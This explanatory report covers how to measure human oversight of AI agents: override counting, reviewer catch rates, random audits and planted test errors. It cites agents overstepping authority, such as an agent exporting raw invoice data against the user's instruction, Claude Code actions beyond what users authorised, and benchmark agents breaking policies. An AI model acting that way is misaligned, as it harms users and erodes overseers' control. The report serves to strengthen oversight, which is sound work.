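# Measuring trust in AI agents: override rates, time to understand actions, and explanation quality

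## What the three measures are and what they are meant to show

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions through software tools. It might issue refunds, edit code, change customer records or send messages. Organisations that adopt one tend to start by having people approve its actions beforehand or check them afterwards. This supervision takes time, and more of it with every task the agent takes on. Eventually someone has to decide whether to give the agent more work, or the same work with fewer checks.

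People often cite three measures as grounds for that decision. The override rate is the share of the agent's actions, done or proposed, that people stop, change, replace or reverse. Time to understand is how long a person needs before they can correctly answer questions about what the agent did. Explanation quality covers several properties of the agent's account of its actions, including whether the account matches what drove the behaviour (faithfulness) and whether a reader can use it to predict what the agent will do (simulatability). Few overrides, quick understanding and good explanations are meant to show that people can safely leave the agent unsupervised.

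*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) states the general assumption that people can intervene less often as the system demonstrates reliability. The World Economic Forum's *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents* (2026) similarly claims that traceable data, clear rules and transparent records of decisions make autonomy "safer to scale". *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of 370 people involved in AI governance decisions, in which 80.2% rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave that rating to audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources. The survey shows demand for these controls, but it cannot show that an agent with good records and few overrides does less harm.

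### An agent at work

*Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco's February 2026 guide for designers, describes a travel assistant that notices an airline has cancelled a traveller's flight. The agent draws up a four-step plan: cancel the booking and process the refund, book a seat on a 2:30 PM non-stop flight, tell the hotel about the late arrival, and email the new itinerary. Before the agent carries out the plan, the traveller sees it above three buttons, for proceeding, editing the plan or handling the problem themselves. Afterwards, a log lists each action next to an undo button, which may expire after, say, fifteen minutes if a booking then becomes final. The traveller can also set how much the agent does alone for each type of task, from only pointing out problems to acting and sending a notice afterwards.

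A person can approve the refund before it happens, take over the job, or reverse it. Many agent products also let people interrupt a run midway, but this can leave a task half finished. A traveller who stops the agent after it cancels a flight and before it rebooks has no seat. Stopping, editing, taking over and undoing are all overrides. If the agent itself pauses to ask which of three flights looks best, that is an escalation and does not count as an override.

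The override rate is easy to collect because each button press is logged, but it means little until an organisation has defined what counts as an override and what counts as an opportunity for one. A larger problem is that the log does not show whether a traveller read all four steps or none of them before pressing "proceed". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, makes the same point about human review of research, noting that a record of accept and reject decisions gives no evidence that the reviewer could tell good output from bad.

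### Trust, reliance and reliability

The word "trust" covers what people say they feel about an agent, how far they rely on it, and how reliable it is. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) separates these meanings in nearly the same way. It uses "trustworthiness" for the properties of the system and its deployment, "trust" for the user's perception of those properties, and "delegation" for the observable transfer of control.

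*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) defines reliability as producing a correct and complete outcome when a user has a legitimate goal, and attributes it to the whole deployed system, including the model's weights, prompts, tools and guardrails. It lists safety, which means staying within permissions and avoiding unauthorised or irreversible actions, as a separate property. The distinction matters because a user who looks only at finished tasks can miss policy violations. On ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents under company policies, agents completed up to 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues. More than a third of the successes therefore involved a violation, though those agents were weak by present standards.

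The idea that people can trust a system too much or too little is older than AI agents. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of frequent false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system failed, so the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Its example of disuse was paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

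Lee and See describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can do and so leads to appropriate use. They thought trust mattered most where complexity and unforeseen situations make it impractical to fully understand the automation, which describes most supervision of agents quite well. For measurement, calibrated trust means that reliance matches reliability in each case, so the person accepts a sound refund and stops a faulty one. Accepting the system's output without checking it is called automation bias, and rejecting good advice because a machine gave it is called algorithm aversion.

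*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies use much the same measures for trust calibration and for appropriate reliance, such as how often a user follows an AI's predictions. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy the tool is and check whether reliance changes with it. That works in a laboratory, where they know how good the tool is. A company with a live agent usually has the reliance figures but no measure of how good the agent is.

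Chiatti and colleagues tested how far stated trust can stand in for reliance in a study of 56 engineering students in Milan. Each student watched seven short videos, answered a question about the order of events in each, and then saw an answer presented as an AI's, though for some participants it was the correct reference answer. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do on a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate fully. Across the 392 trials, the rank correlation between trust and intended delegation was 0.522, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

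When a participant's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. But participants still chose to check or reject in 172 of the 217 trials with a rating of 3 or 4 (79.3%), and they chose to verify in 37 of the 64 trials with the top rating. Willingness to delegate also rose gradually over the session, while trust showed no such trend. The rise could reflect learning, comfort or tiredness.

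Chiatti and colleagues also gave some participants an explanation in the form of an editable diagram of the events behind the answer. These participants chose to delegate more, although the groups were small and the estimate very uncertain. Their trust and delegation matched no more closely than other participants' did. The study measured only intentions, since nobody handed over a real task and the choices had no consequences for the participants. The correlation between trust and delegation also doesn't account for whether the AI's answer was right, so checking at high trust may have been sensible. At least for people like these, the result does rule out reading a trust survey as a record of how much checking goes on.

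Stated trust can also change when reliability does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran an experiment with a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in images. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone believed it got worse over time, though its accuracy never changed. In two further experiments, participants adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. In these experiments, correcting the system no longer lowered trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought the system was improving when it was not. A reviewer who spends the day correcting an agent's refunds may therefore come to trust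 it less for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

### The published proposals

The clearest proposal about overrides comes from management research. *When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) defines the override rate as the proportion of AI recommendations that a team reverses, and override accuracy as how often those reversals are correct. It calls both measures "core indicators of calibrated trust" and places them in a five-stage team routine that ends with the team revising its trust based on feedback. Its worked examples are a credit-scoring agent and a customer service assistant.

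Adding override accuracy is an improvement, because an override can itself be a mistake. But both numbers leave out the faulty actions that nobody stopped. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds in a week and 50 of them are wrong. If a reviewer reverses four of the wrong ones and no others, the override rate is 0.4% and the override accuracy is 100%, but 46 wrong refunds still go out.

Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, goes further and attaches numbers to the controls in the travel example.

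| Measure | Calculation | Target or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance ratio | Plans accepted without edits, out of plans shown | Above 85% |
| Override frequency | "Handle it myself" clicks, out of plans shown | Above 10%: review the model |
| Reversion rate | Undone actions, out of all actions | Above 5% for a task: switch off automation for that task |
| Escalation frequency | Agent's requests for help, out of all tasks | 5–15% is healthy |
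| Calibration score | Correlation between the agent's stated confidence and users' acceptance | Above 0.8 |

Yocco describes the targets as "representative benchmarks based on industry standards" and advises readers to adjust them to the risk in their field. The article cites no source for those standards and no data linking any of the targets to errors or losses. It uses high acceptance and low undo rates to choose the first low-risk tasks for full automation, but users who click through without reading would produce the same rates. The calibration score has a related flaw, since it rises when people follow the agent's confidence, whether or not that confidence is warranted.

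There is also little to compare a 10% trigger with. In *Adoption Telemetry*, a consultant's proposal for measuring how firms adopt AI, Young (2026) looked for a population-wide figure on how often agents' work is accepted, overridden, escalated or abandoned, and found none. The closest figures differ widely and measure other things. Clinicians override around 90% of the alerts from decision-support software (49% to 96% across studies), but dismissing an alert is different from reversing delegated work. Vendors of customer service agents report escalation rates from 2% to 26%, which Young treats as marketing claims.

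Some writers interpret the override rate the opposite way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for AI-assisted home search, expects a healthy product to show "meaningful overrides", especially among experienced buyers. It treats a high acceptance rate as a warning sign when users rarely open the explanations. It supports this view with a finding that people who challenged AI suggestions felt more confident in their decisions, which is again a report of a feeling. Young comes closer to the problem, which is that high completion with few escalations and no overrides makes a deployment look its best, but is also what appears when people stop reviewing and rubber-stamp the work. The right interpretation depends on what the system is for. If it is designed for human review, work finished without any may mean that people are bypassing the review, whereas if it is designed for autonomy,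 the same result may mean success.

For power grids, vehicles and other critical systems, Al-Refai and colleagues propose a standard scorecard that developers would publish beside task success, much as they publish model cards (short, standard descriptions). It would cover the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of violations, robustness to rare events, the usefulness of explanations, the completeness of audit records and how people override the system. Usefully, it would report harmful actions and human behaviour together. It is still a proposal, with no thresholds and no test of whether systems with better scores go on to have fewer accidents. Scoring explanations would be demanding, because it would require studies of whether they improve people's decisions under realistic time pressure.

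Proposals for measuring time to understand are less developed. Yocco suggests checking whether test participants can list a plan's steps ten seconds after it disappears from the screen, and whether people spend longer on plans that the agent marks as uncertain. The ten-second test checks memory of a short list, so a participant could pass it without noticing an error in the plan, such as a refund going to the wrong card.

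*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests using the agent's own record to decide how much to delegate, with full delegation for tasks where it behaves consistently and safely and human checkpoints where its behaviour is hard to predict. This takes more testing than reading a log of reviewers' button presses, but it leaves reviewers out of the decision, so their fatigue can't distort the result.

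### Safe scaling

All of these proposals need to be judged against an outcome, which here is safe scaling. Safe scaling means giving agents more tasks, more autonomy or more consequential work without serious unintended harm rising above a stated limit. This definition follows the usual engineering view of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which Al-Refai and colleagues also adopt. The stated limit defines which risks are unacceptable.

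An organisation can check this outcome only if it defines the terms in writing before it expands. Suppose a refund agent is about to go from 2,000 refunds a week to 20,000. Its operator might define serious harm as any wrong payment above $500 that the company fails to recover within thirty days, plus any disclosure of one customer's data to another. The operator would also have to say whether the limit applies to the rate of serious harm or to the total. If one refund in 2,000 causes serious harm and the rate holds steady, the expansion raises the total from one case a week to ten. The operator may or may not find that acceptable, but the override rate would be the same before and after the expansion.

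It also needs a way to find harm that does not depend on the reviewers. If the only recorded errors are the ones reviewers caught, a team that stops looking will record both fewer overrides and less harm, and the measure will seem to work. Counting harm independently makes it possible to test whether a good value on these measures today means less harm when use grows. A good value could mislead because reviewers were inattentive from the start. It could also be sound at 2,000 refunds a week but stop being informative at 20,000, when the cases are stranger and reviewers have less time for each one.

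## Counting overrides

Two teams running the same agent can report override rates that differ tenfold because they count different acts as overrides and divide by different numbers of opportunities to override. An organisation should therefore write down its choices before it collects any data. It needs to first list the acts that count, then choose the denominator for each, then log enough to connect each act to the output it overrode, and finally record the person's reason.

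### Listing the acts

Most published override counts come from coding agents, which write and run software. A developer can override these agents at several points. Before running a command, the agent may show a permission prompt, which the developer can deny. Before a longer job, it may present a plan, which the developer can reject or edit. While the agent works, the developer can interrupt it, or take over and finish by hand. The developer can also reverse the work afterwards, sometimes days later and in a different program.

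Not every product allows every kind of override. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, lists five kinds of authority that an operator can give people: approving every action beforehand, approving only high-risk ones, interrupting at any time, taking direct control, and inspecting the result afterwards. People can make an override only if they have the matching authority. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found that users of five of them could not easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing. An interruption rate of zero for one of those agents is not evidence of trust, so the accurate entry is "not available".

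Ordinary conversation is harder to classify, because a developer who types "no, use the existing function" changes what the agent does without pressing a button. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply. They pushed back in their next message after another 45.7%. Counting typed objections as overrides raises the rate from 4.5% to 50.2%. A language model labelled the objections, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

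One scheme sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is still broken. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, instead uses the categories "corrected", "rejected", "interrupted" and "redirected". Its "rejected" category covers both refusing a tool call and reverting finished work, which most operators would want to count separately. Either scheme can work, but rates from the two are not comparable.

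Steering an agent also differs from replacing it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each of their tasks with agents. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, human intervention moved 76.0% forward. Most of that help was adding context, clarifying requirements, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. Partial edits made up 3.2% and takeovers 0.7%. For these tasks, an organisation would report under 1% if it counted only takeovers and 76% if it counted all human help. Under the definition used here, changing the agent's method is an override, but answering a question about the requirements is not. These figures rely on participants' memory and cover only tasks that ran into difficulty, so they aren't rates for agent work in general.

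Escalations don't count as overrides. Permission prompts can look the same on screen, but the product's rules trigger them, and a denial counts as an override because a person has decided against a particular action.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording work that people and agents share. It logs approval, rejection, override, abstention and escalation as separate entries. It also distinguishes a deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout. Without that distinction, a prompt that expires while the reviewer is away can be recorded as a denial.

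Automatic blocks also need to be counted separately from reviewers' denials. Even if a person wrote the rule that blocked an action, nobody judged that particular action, so counting the block as a denial would overstate how vigilant reviewers are. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. The experiment measured the share of overreaching actions blocked separately from the number of prompts that participants had to answer. The paper also reports how many of the required actions went through, since a system could block more overreach by blocking more of everything.

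### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a software team logs a month of work with a coding agent. The log covers 40 sessions, with 400 turns, 2,000 permission prompts and 25 plans.

| Override | Count | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied permission prompts | 60 | 2,000 prompts | 3% |
| Interrupted turns | 36 | 400 turns | 9% |
| Rejected plans | 10 | 25 plans | 40% |
| Sessions with any override | 30 | 40 sessions | 75% |

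All four figures are override rates for the same agent in the same month. A vendor could advertise 3% and a critic could cite 75%, and both would have calculated correctly. Yocco's threshold for reviewing the model, an override frequency above 10%, would be met if overrides were counted by plan but not if they were counted by prompt.

The 40% concerns whether the agent understood the job before starting, while the 3% concerns single steps within a job that someone had usually already agreed to. The session rate depends heavily on session length. If users interrupt 9% of turns at random, a ten-turn session has a 61% chance of containing at least one interruption (1 − 0.91¹⁰), and a twenty-turn session has an 85% chance. If a team starts giving its agent longer jobs, the session rate will rise even if the agent gets no worse.

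Rates per prompt depend on how the product groups its requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 2,000 commands one at a time, and developers deny 60 of them, or 3%. If an update makes the agent ask once for every four commands, there are only 500 prompts. If the 60 commands fall into 50 of those groups and developers deny each one, the denial rate rises to 10%, even though the agent proposed the same commands and developers objected to the same ones. The log should therefore include the product version.

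Some sessions contain no approval prompts because many coding agents let the user approve everything in advance. If 16 of the 40 sessions ran that way, all 2,000 prompts came from the other 24, and the 3% override rate applies only to those. Users approved the other 97% of prompts, whether or not they had read them.

Adding the rows together gives 106 denials, interruptions and rejections out of 2,425 prompts, turns and plans in the log. This 4.4% rate isn't useful because it mostly reflects how many prompts the product shows. The rows can also overlap. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was presenting a finished plan, although that step made up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Users were stopping the agent just before it started changing code. A team could record such a stop as an interruption or as a rejected plan, so it needs a rule to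 avoid counting it twice.

### Linking each override to an output

A denied prompt is easy to log because the request and the answer are recorded together. Later reversals are much harder to log. Suppose an agent issues a refund on Monday and a supervisor cancels it on Thursday in the payment system, under her own name. The agent's log shows a successful refund, and the payment system shows a cancellation. Unless the two records share an identifier, nobody can count this as an override.

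To detect from production data that a person preferred their own answer to the agent's, an evaluator must link a later human action to an earlier agent output. Production systems often do not record that link, which Young identifies as the main practical obstacle to measuring overrides this way. He proposes giving every piece of agent work one of five outcomes: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated, or abandoned. He did not implement the proposal, partly because each deployment would need its own specification for linking actions to outputs.

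Baumann and colleagues show how much work it takes to reconstruct afterwards what happened to an agent's code. They replayed every file change the agent made, tagged each line as either the agent's or already there, and compared the result with the version the developer finally saved to the project. People had deleted 29.8% of the agent's code by then, and much of this would never have shown up as a complaint in the chat. To check that deletion meant rejection, they examined 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form. They could match sessions to saved code unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. They also miss the most complete rejections, because the tool never publishes a session if the developer abandons all of the agent's output.

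Studies that use only chat logs miss more overrides. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and counted only breakdowns that drew a visible objection from the developer. The paper states that silent rejections and direct edits are outside its scope. Counting only direct edits would also miss many overrides. In *Atria Dawn*, 354 of 627 outputs were substantively revised. The AI made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of those cases, and a person edited directly in 19.2%.

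It's easier to link a later change to an agent's action if the link is set up when the agent acts. For each proposed action, the log should record an identifier, the user and session, the time, what the action would do, and whether a person, a rule or a setting permitted it. The identifier must then be stored with the output in the payment system, code repository or customer database, so that any later change there can refer to it. CHAP takes a similar approach, in which an override includes a comparison of the original and changed versions, a rationale, tags and a link to the agent's output.

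Later reversals also need a time limit. If the team counts reversals made within thirty days of a refund, including last week's refunds artificially lowers the rate, because some of them may still be reversed.

Few teams seem to keep the logs needed to count overrides. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 41 (20%) reported logging or auditing what their agents do. The respondents were volunteers, many of them freelancers, so the figure may not hold for large companies.

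### Claude Code users and their reasons

The largest published count of overrides comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it could examine only single actions on the API because it has no reliable way to group them into sessions. The interruption figures therefore come from Claude Code alone.

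New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in around 9%. The share of sessions with full auto-approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

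The two trends are partly connected because a developer who turns on full auto-approval can no longer deny a prompt, so an objection that would once have been a denial now has to be an interruption or a later reversal. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product starts everyone off with manual approval. The heaviest users may also have differed from the rest from the beginning. These curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. The count alone can't show whether more interruptions mean closer supervision or a worse agent.

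Anthropic also grouped the reasons for interrupting, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

| Reason for interrupting Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to proceed alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change requirements partway through | 5% |

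In at least 19% of interruptions, the agent had apparently done nothing wrong: the user had enough help, wanted to do the next part, or had a change of mind. Another 17% were about slowness or excess, which may annoy a user even when the work is correct. The largest group includes both corrections and context that the user had left out. The listed reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that they are not exhaustive. If the 36 interruptions in the worked log had the same mix, about 12 would involve corrections or missing context, 6 would be about slowness or excess, 7 would involve no apparent fault, and 11 would have no known reason.

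Claude sorted these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying conversations. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could, and found that on the API Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The study covers one vendor's models, and its session data come from one product used overwhelmingly for programming, where people can test the output before relying on it.

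The independent sample partly supports Anthropic's findings. Baumann and colleagues found a 4.5% interruption rate, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The results on escalations differ, however. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found clarification stops in about 3% of turns, fewer than the interruptions. The users and tasks differ, and the two teams may count clarifications differently. Combining interruptions and clarifications into one count of "times the agent stopped" would have hidden this disagreement.

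When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% selected the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond the request. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers who chose each reason, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, which are shares of interruptions. Developers seem to remember stepping in mostly over disagreements about the task, and less often over danger.

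A team can collect reasons with a short menu that appears after each override. Useful options would separate an unsafe or unauthorised action, a factual or technical mistake, a poor approach, missing context, a changed request, slowness, and the user simply wanting to do the next part. CHAP adds a field that records whether the person kept the agent's intent. Rewording a refund email keeps the intent, while refusing the refund replaces it, and the agent needs a different fix in each case. The menu still records only the reviewer's opinion. Shahid and colleagues caution that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, and that override records are not automatically ground truth. Someone else therefore has to check a sample later to calculate override accuracy.

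### Consequences and repeat users

A simple override rate counts correcting a variable name the same as stopping the deletion of customer data. Minor events are far more common than serious ones. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.5% of the breakdowns they found took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million API actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent could become much worse at handling irreversible actions with little change in its overall override rate.

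One response is to weight each event by its consequence, but the result can then depend heavily on the weights chosen. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 prompts in the worked log concerned high-consequence actions, and developers denied 10 of those and 50 of the 1,900 routine prompts. The unweighted override rate is 3%. Counting each high-consequence prompt ten times, in both the numerator and the denominator, raises the rate to 5.2%, and counting it a hundred times raises it to 8.8%. Reporting the two groups separately, as 10% of high-consequence prompts and 2.6% of routine ones, avoids having to choose weights.

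The team should assign those groups before seeing the outcome, based on what the action could do, such as how much money it involves or whether anyone can undo it. Judging severity afterwards is unreliable. Two researchers in Tang and colleagues' study labelled the same 100 breakdowns and agreed on how serious the damage was in 71% of cases. The language model that labelled the full set matched the agreed answer on severity in only 64% of cases, its worst result for any label.

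Some users also override agents far more than others. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in eleven kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. The ratings measure autonomy, not overrides, but developers who give agents different amounts of autonomy probably also differ in how they use the deny button.

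Suppose eight developers answered the 2,000 prompts, 250 each. One developer denied 46 and the other seven denied two each. The overall rate is still 3%, but the cautious developer's rate is 18.4% and everyone else's is 0.8%. If that developer moves to another team, the overall rate falls by almost three-quarters even though the agent hasn't changed.

Clustering also makes the rate much less certain than it would be if all 2,000 decisions were independent. Assuming independence gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 3.7%, while treating the eight developers as the independent units gives a rough interval from zero to about 8%. The permission-policy experiment accounts for repeated decisions from the same participant in its analysis. A team without a statistician can list each user's rate beside the overall rate, or recalculate the overall rate with each user left out in turn. Projects need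 the same check, since about 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions came from a single repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool.

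## Checking whether reviewers catch faulty actions

A team can't tell from its override rate whether reviewers stop the right actions, even if it counts every denial, interruption and reversal correctly. The rate combines correct and mistaken overrides and leaves out the faulty actions that reviewers approved.

### One rate and three unknowns

Suppose an agent proposes many actions, and a reviewer approves or stops each one. Let e be the faulty-action rate, the share of proposed actions that the reviewer should stop. Let c be the catch rate, the share of faulty actions that the reviewer stops, and let f be the false override rate, the share of sound actions that the reviewer stops.

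Faulty actions make up a share e of the total and the reviewer stops a fraction c of them, so they contribute e·c to the override rate. Sound actions make up the other 1 − e and the reviewer stops a fraction f of them, which contributes (1 − e)·f. Therefore:

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

An override log gives only the override rate, the left-hand side of the equation. One equation isn't enough to determine three unknowns, so very different agents and reviewers can produce the same rate. The table shows two such agent-reviewer pairs, with counts for 10,000 proposed actions.

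| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty-action rate (e) | 1% | 15% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 13.6% |
| False override rate (f) | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Faulty actions stopped | 90 | 204 |
| Faulty actions approved | 10 | 1,296 |
| Sound actions stopped | 208 | 94 |
| Sound actions approved | 9,692 | 8,406 |
| **Override rate** | **3.0%** | **3.0%** |
| **Override accuracy** | **30%** | **69%** |

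With Agent A, 0.1% of all proposed actions are faults that get past the reviewer, compared with about 13% for Agent B. Agent B's catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports it for a group of paid testers. Agent B's faulty-action rate is invented but plausible. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI systems that review code, counted 6,973 patches to the web framework Django that had passed their tests. A second set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them (16.7%).

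Override accuracy, which Atanassova and colleagues recommend reporting beside the override rate, makes the comparison worse. It equals e·c divided by the override rate, so it tends to rise when the agent makes more mistakes. A reviewer who stopped actions at random would be right 1% of the time with Agent A and 15% of the time with Agent B, because more of Agent B's actions are faulty. Agent A's reviewer does thirty times better than chance and Agent B's does less than five times better, yet Agent B has the higher override accuracy.

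Real data show a similar failure when the reviewers improve and the agent stays the same. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made twelve decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

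| Approval screen | Catch rate | False override rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 |

Suppose reviewers kept these catch and false override rates with an agent whose actions were faulty 1% of the time. Moving from the plainest screen to the last one would raise the override rate from 8.7% to 14.8%, while override accuracy would stay at about 5%. Reviewers would miss less than half as many faults, but a manager who saw only the override rate and override accuracy would conclude that they were interrupting more often without judging the actions any better.

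The last column, c − f, does show the improvement. This difference, called Youden's J, is zero for a reviewer who stops faulty and sound actions equally often and 100 points for a perfect reviewer. It doesn't depend on how many faults the agent makes. However, it counts a missed fault and a false override as equally bad, which is wrong for most high-consequence work, so a team should still report c and f separately.

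The volunteers' results are less certain than the steady progression in the table suggests. After adjustment for task and trial order, the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it.

### Auditing approved actions

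An override log doesn't record how many approved actions were faulty, but a random audit of those actions can estimate the number. In the worked log, for example, the team's developers denied 60 of 2,000 permission prompts and approved 1,940.

1. Draw 200 of the approved actions at random. Actions that somebody complained about don't make a random sample.
2. Mix them with the 60 denied actions and remove any sign of what the developer decided.
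3. Have someone else judge whether each action was faulty, using what the developer could have known and, where possible, what happened later.
4. Scale the result for the 200 up to all 1,940.

Suppose the auditor finds that 41 of the 60 denials were correct and that 26 of the 200 approved actions (13%) were faulty. At that rate, about 252 of the 1,940 approved actions were faulty. Adding the 41 that developers stopped gives 293 faulty actions, so e is 14.7% and c is 41 ÷ 293, or 14%. The other 19 denials stopped sound actions, of which there were about 1,707, so f is 1.1%. These values suggest that the team's agent resembles Agent B.

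The 95% interval for 26 faults in a sample of 200 is about 9% to 18%, which puts the catch rate between about 10% and 19%. The interval would be even wider if a few developers made most of the decisions.

The audit is much less informative if the team's agent resembles Agent A. Out of 2,000 actions, 20 would be faulty and developers would stop 18, leaving two faults among 1,940 approved actions. A sample of 200 has about an 80% chance of containing neither. When an audit finds no faults, the upper 95% limit on the fault rate is roughly three divided by the sample size, or 1.5% here. Up to 29 faulty actions could therefore have been approved, and the catch rate could be anything from 38% to 100%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited actions, more than the team approved all month. For low-stakes work, it may still be enough to know that at most 1.5% of approved actions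 were faulty, even if the team can't tell how much the reviewers reduced that rate.

The auditor's mistakes also matter more when faults are rare. An auditor who wrongly marks 1% of sound actions as faulty would report about two faults in a sample of 200 from Agent A, and probably neither would be real. A second person should check every reported fault before it enters the calculation. Teams can also audit a larger share of the high-consequence actions, provided they reweight the results when estimating the overall rate.

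Measuring how often reviewers catch faulty actions requires a random sample, not a collection of known failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which its coding agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. An employee had either denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excluded faults that nobody noticed. The set can be used to test an automated check, which missed 17% of the actions (with only 52, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%). But it would badly overstate the catch rate of Anthropic's employees, because some actions were included on the basis of an employee's denial.

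### Planting errors

When real faults are too rare to audit, a team can test reviewers with planted ones. The team writes faulty actions that the agent might take, such as sending a refund to the wrong card or running a command that deletes a shared folder. At random moments, the approval screen shows one of these instead of the agent's real request. The system records the reviewer's decision, discards the planted action even if the reviewer approved it, and then shows the real request. The catch rate for each kind of fault is the share of planted faults of that kind that reviewers stop.

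The team also needs planted actions that look risky but are sound, because a reviewer could score 100% on planted errors by refusing everything. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses this design to test automated approval systems, pairing each dangerous task with a safe counterpart. TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of the safe ones, so its blocks did not distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones. The paper's own system, CAPER, which examines a command's observed effects, blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones.

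With c and f measured, a team can rearrange the override equation to estimate how often the agent itself is at fault:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

For Agent B this gives (3.0 − 1.1) ÷ (13.6 − 1.1), or about 15%. When faults are rare, a small error in the false override rate, f, can change the estimate a lot. If a team measured Agent A's f as 2.5% when it was really 2.1%, the team's estimate of e would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. Measuring f that precisely would take thousands of planted sound actions.

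The number of planted errors also affects how precisely a team can measure the catch rate. If reviewers catch 4 out of 30, the catch rate is 13%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 30%. With so few planted errors, most teams could not detect a moderate decline from one month to the next.

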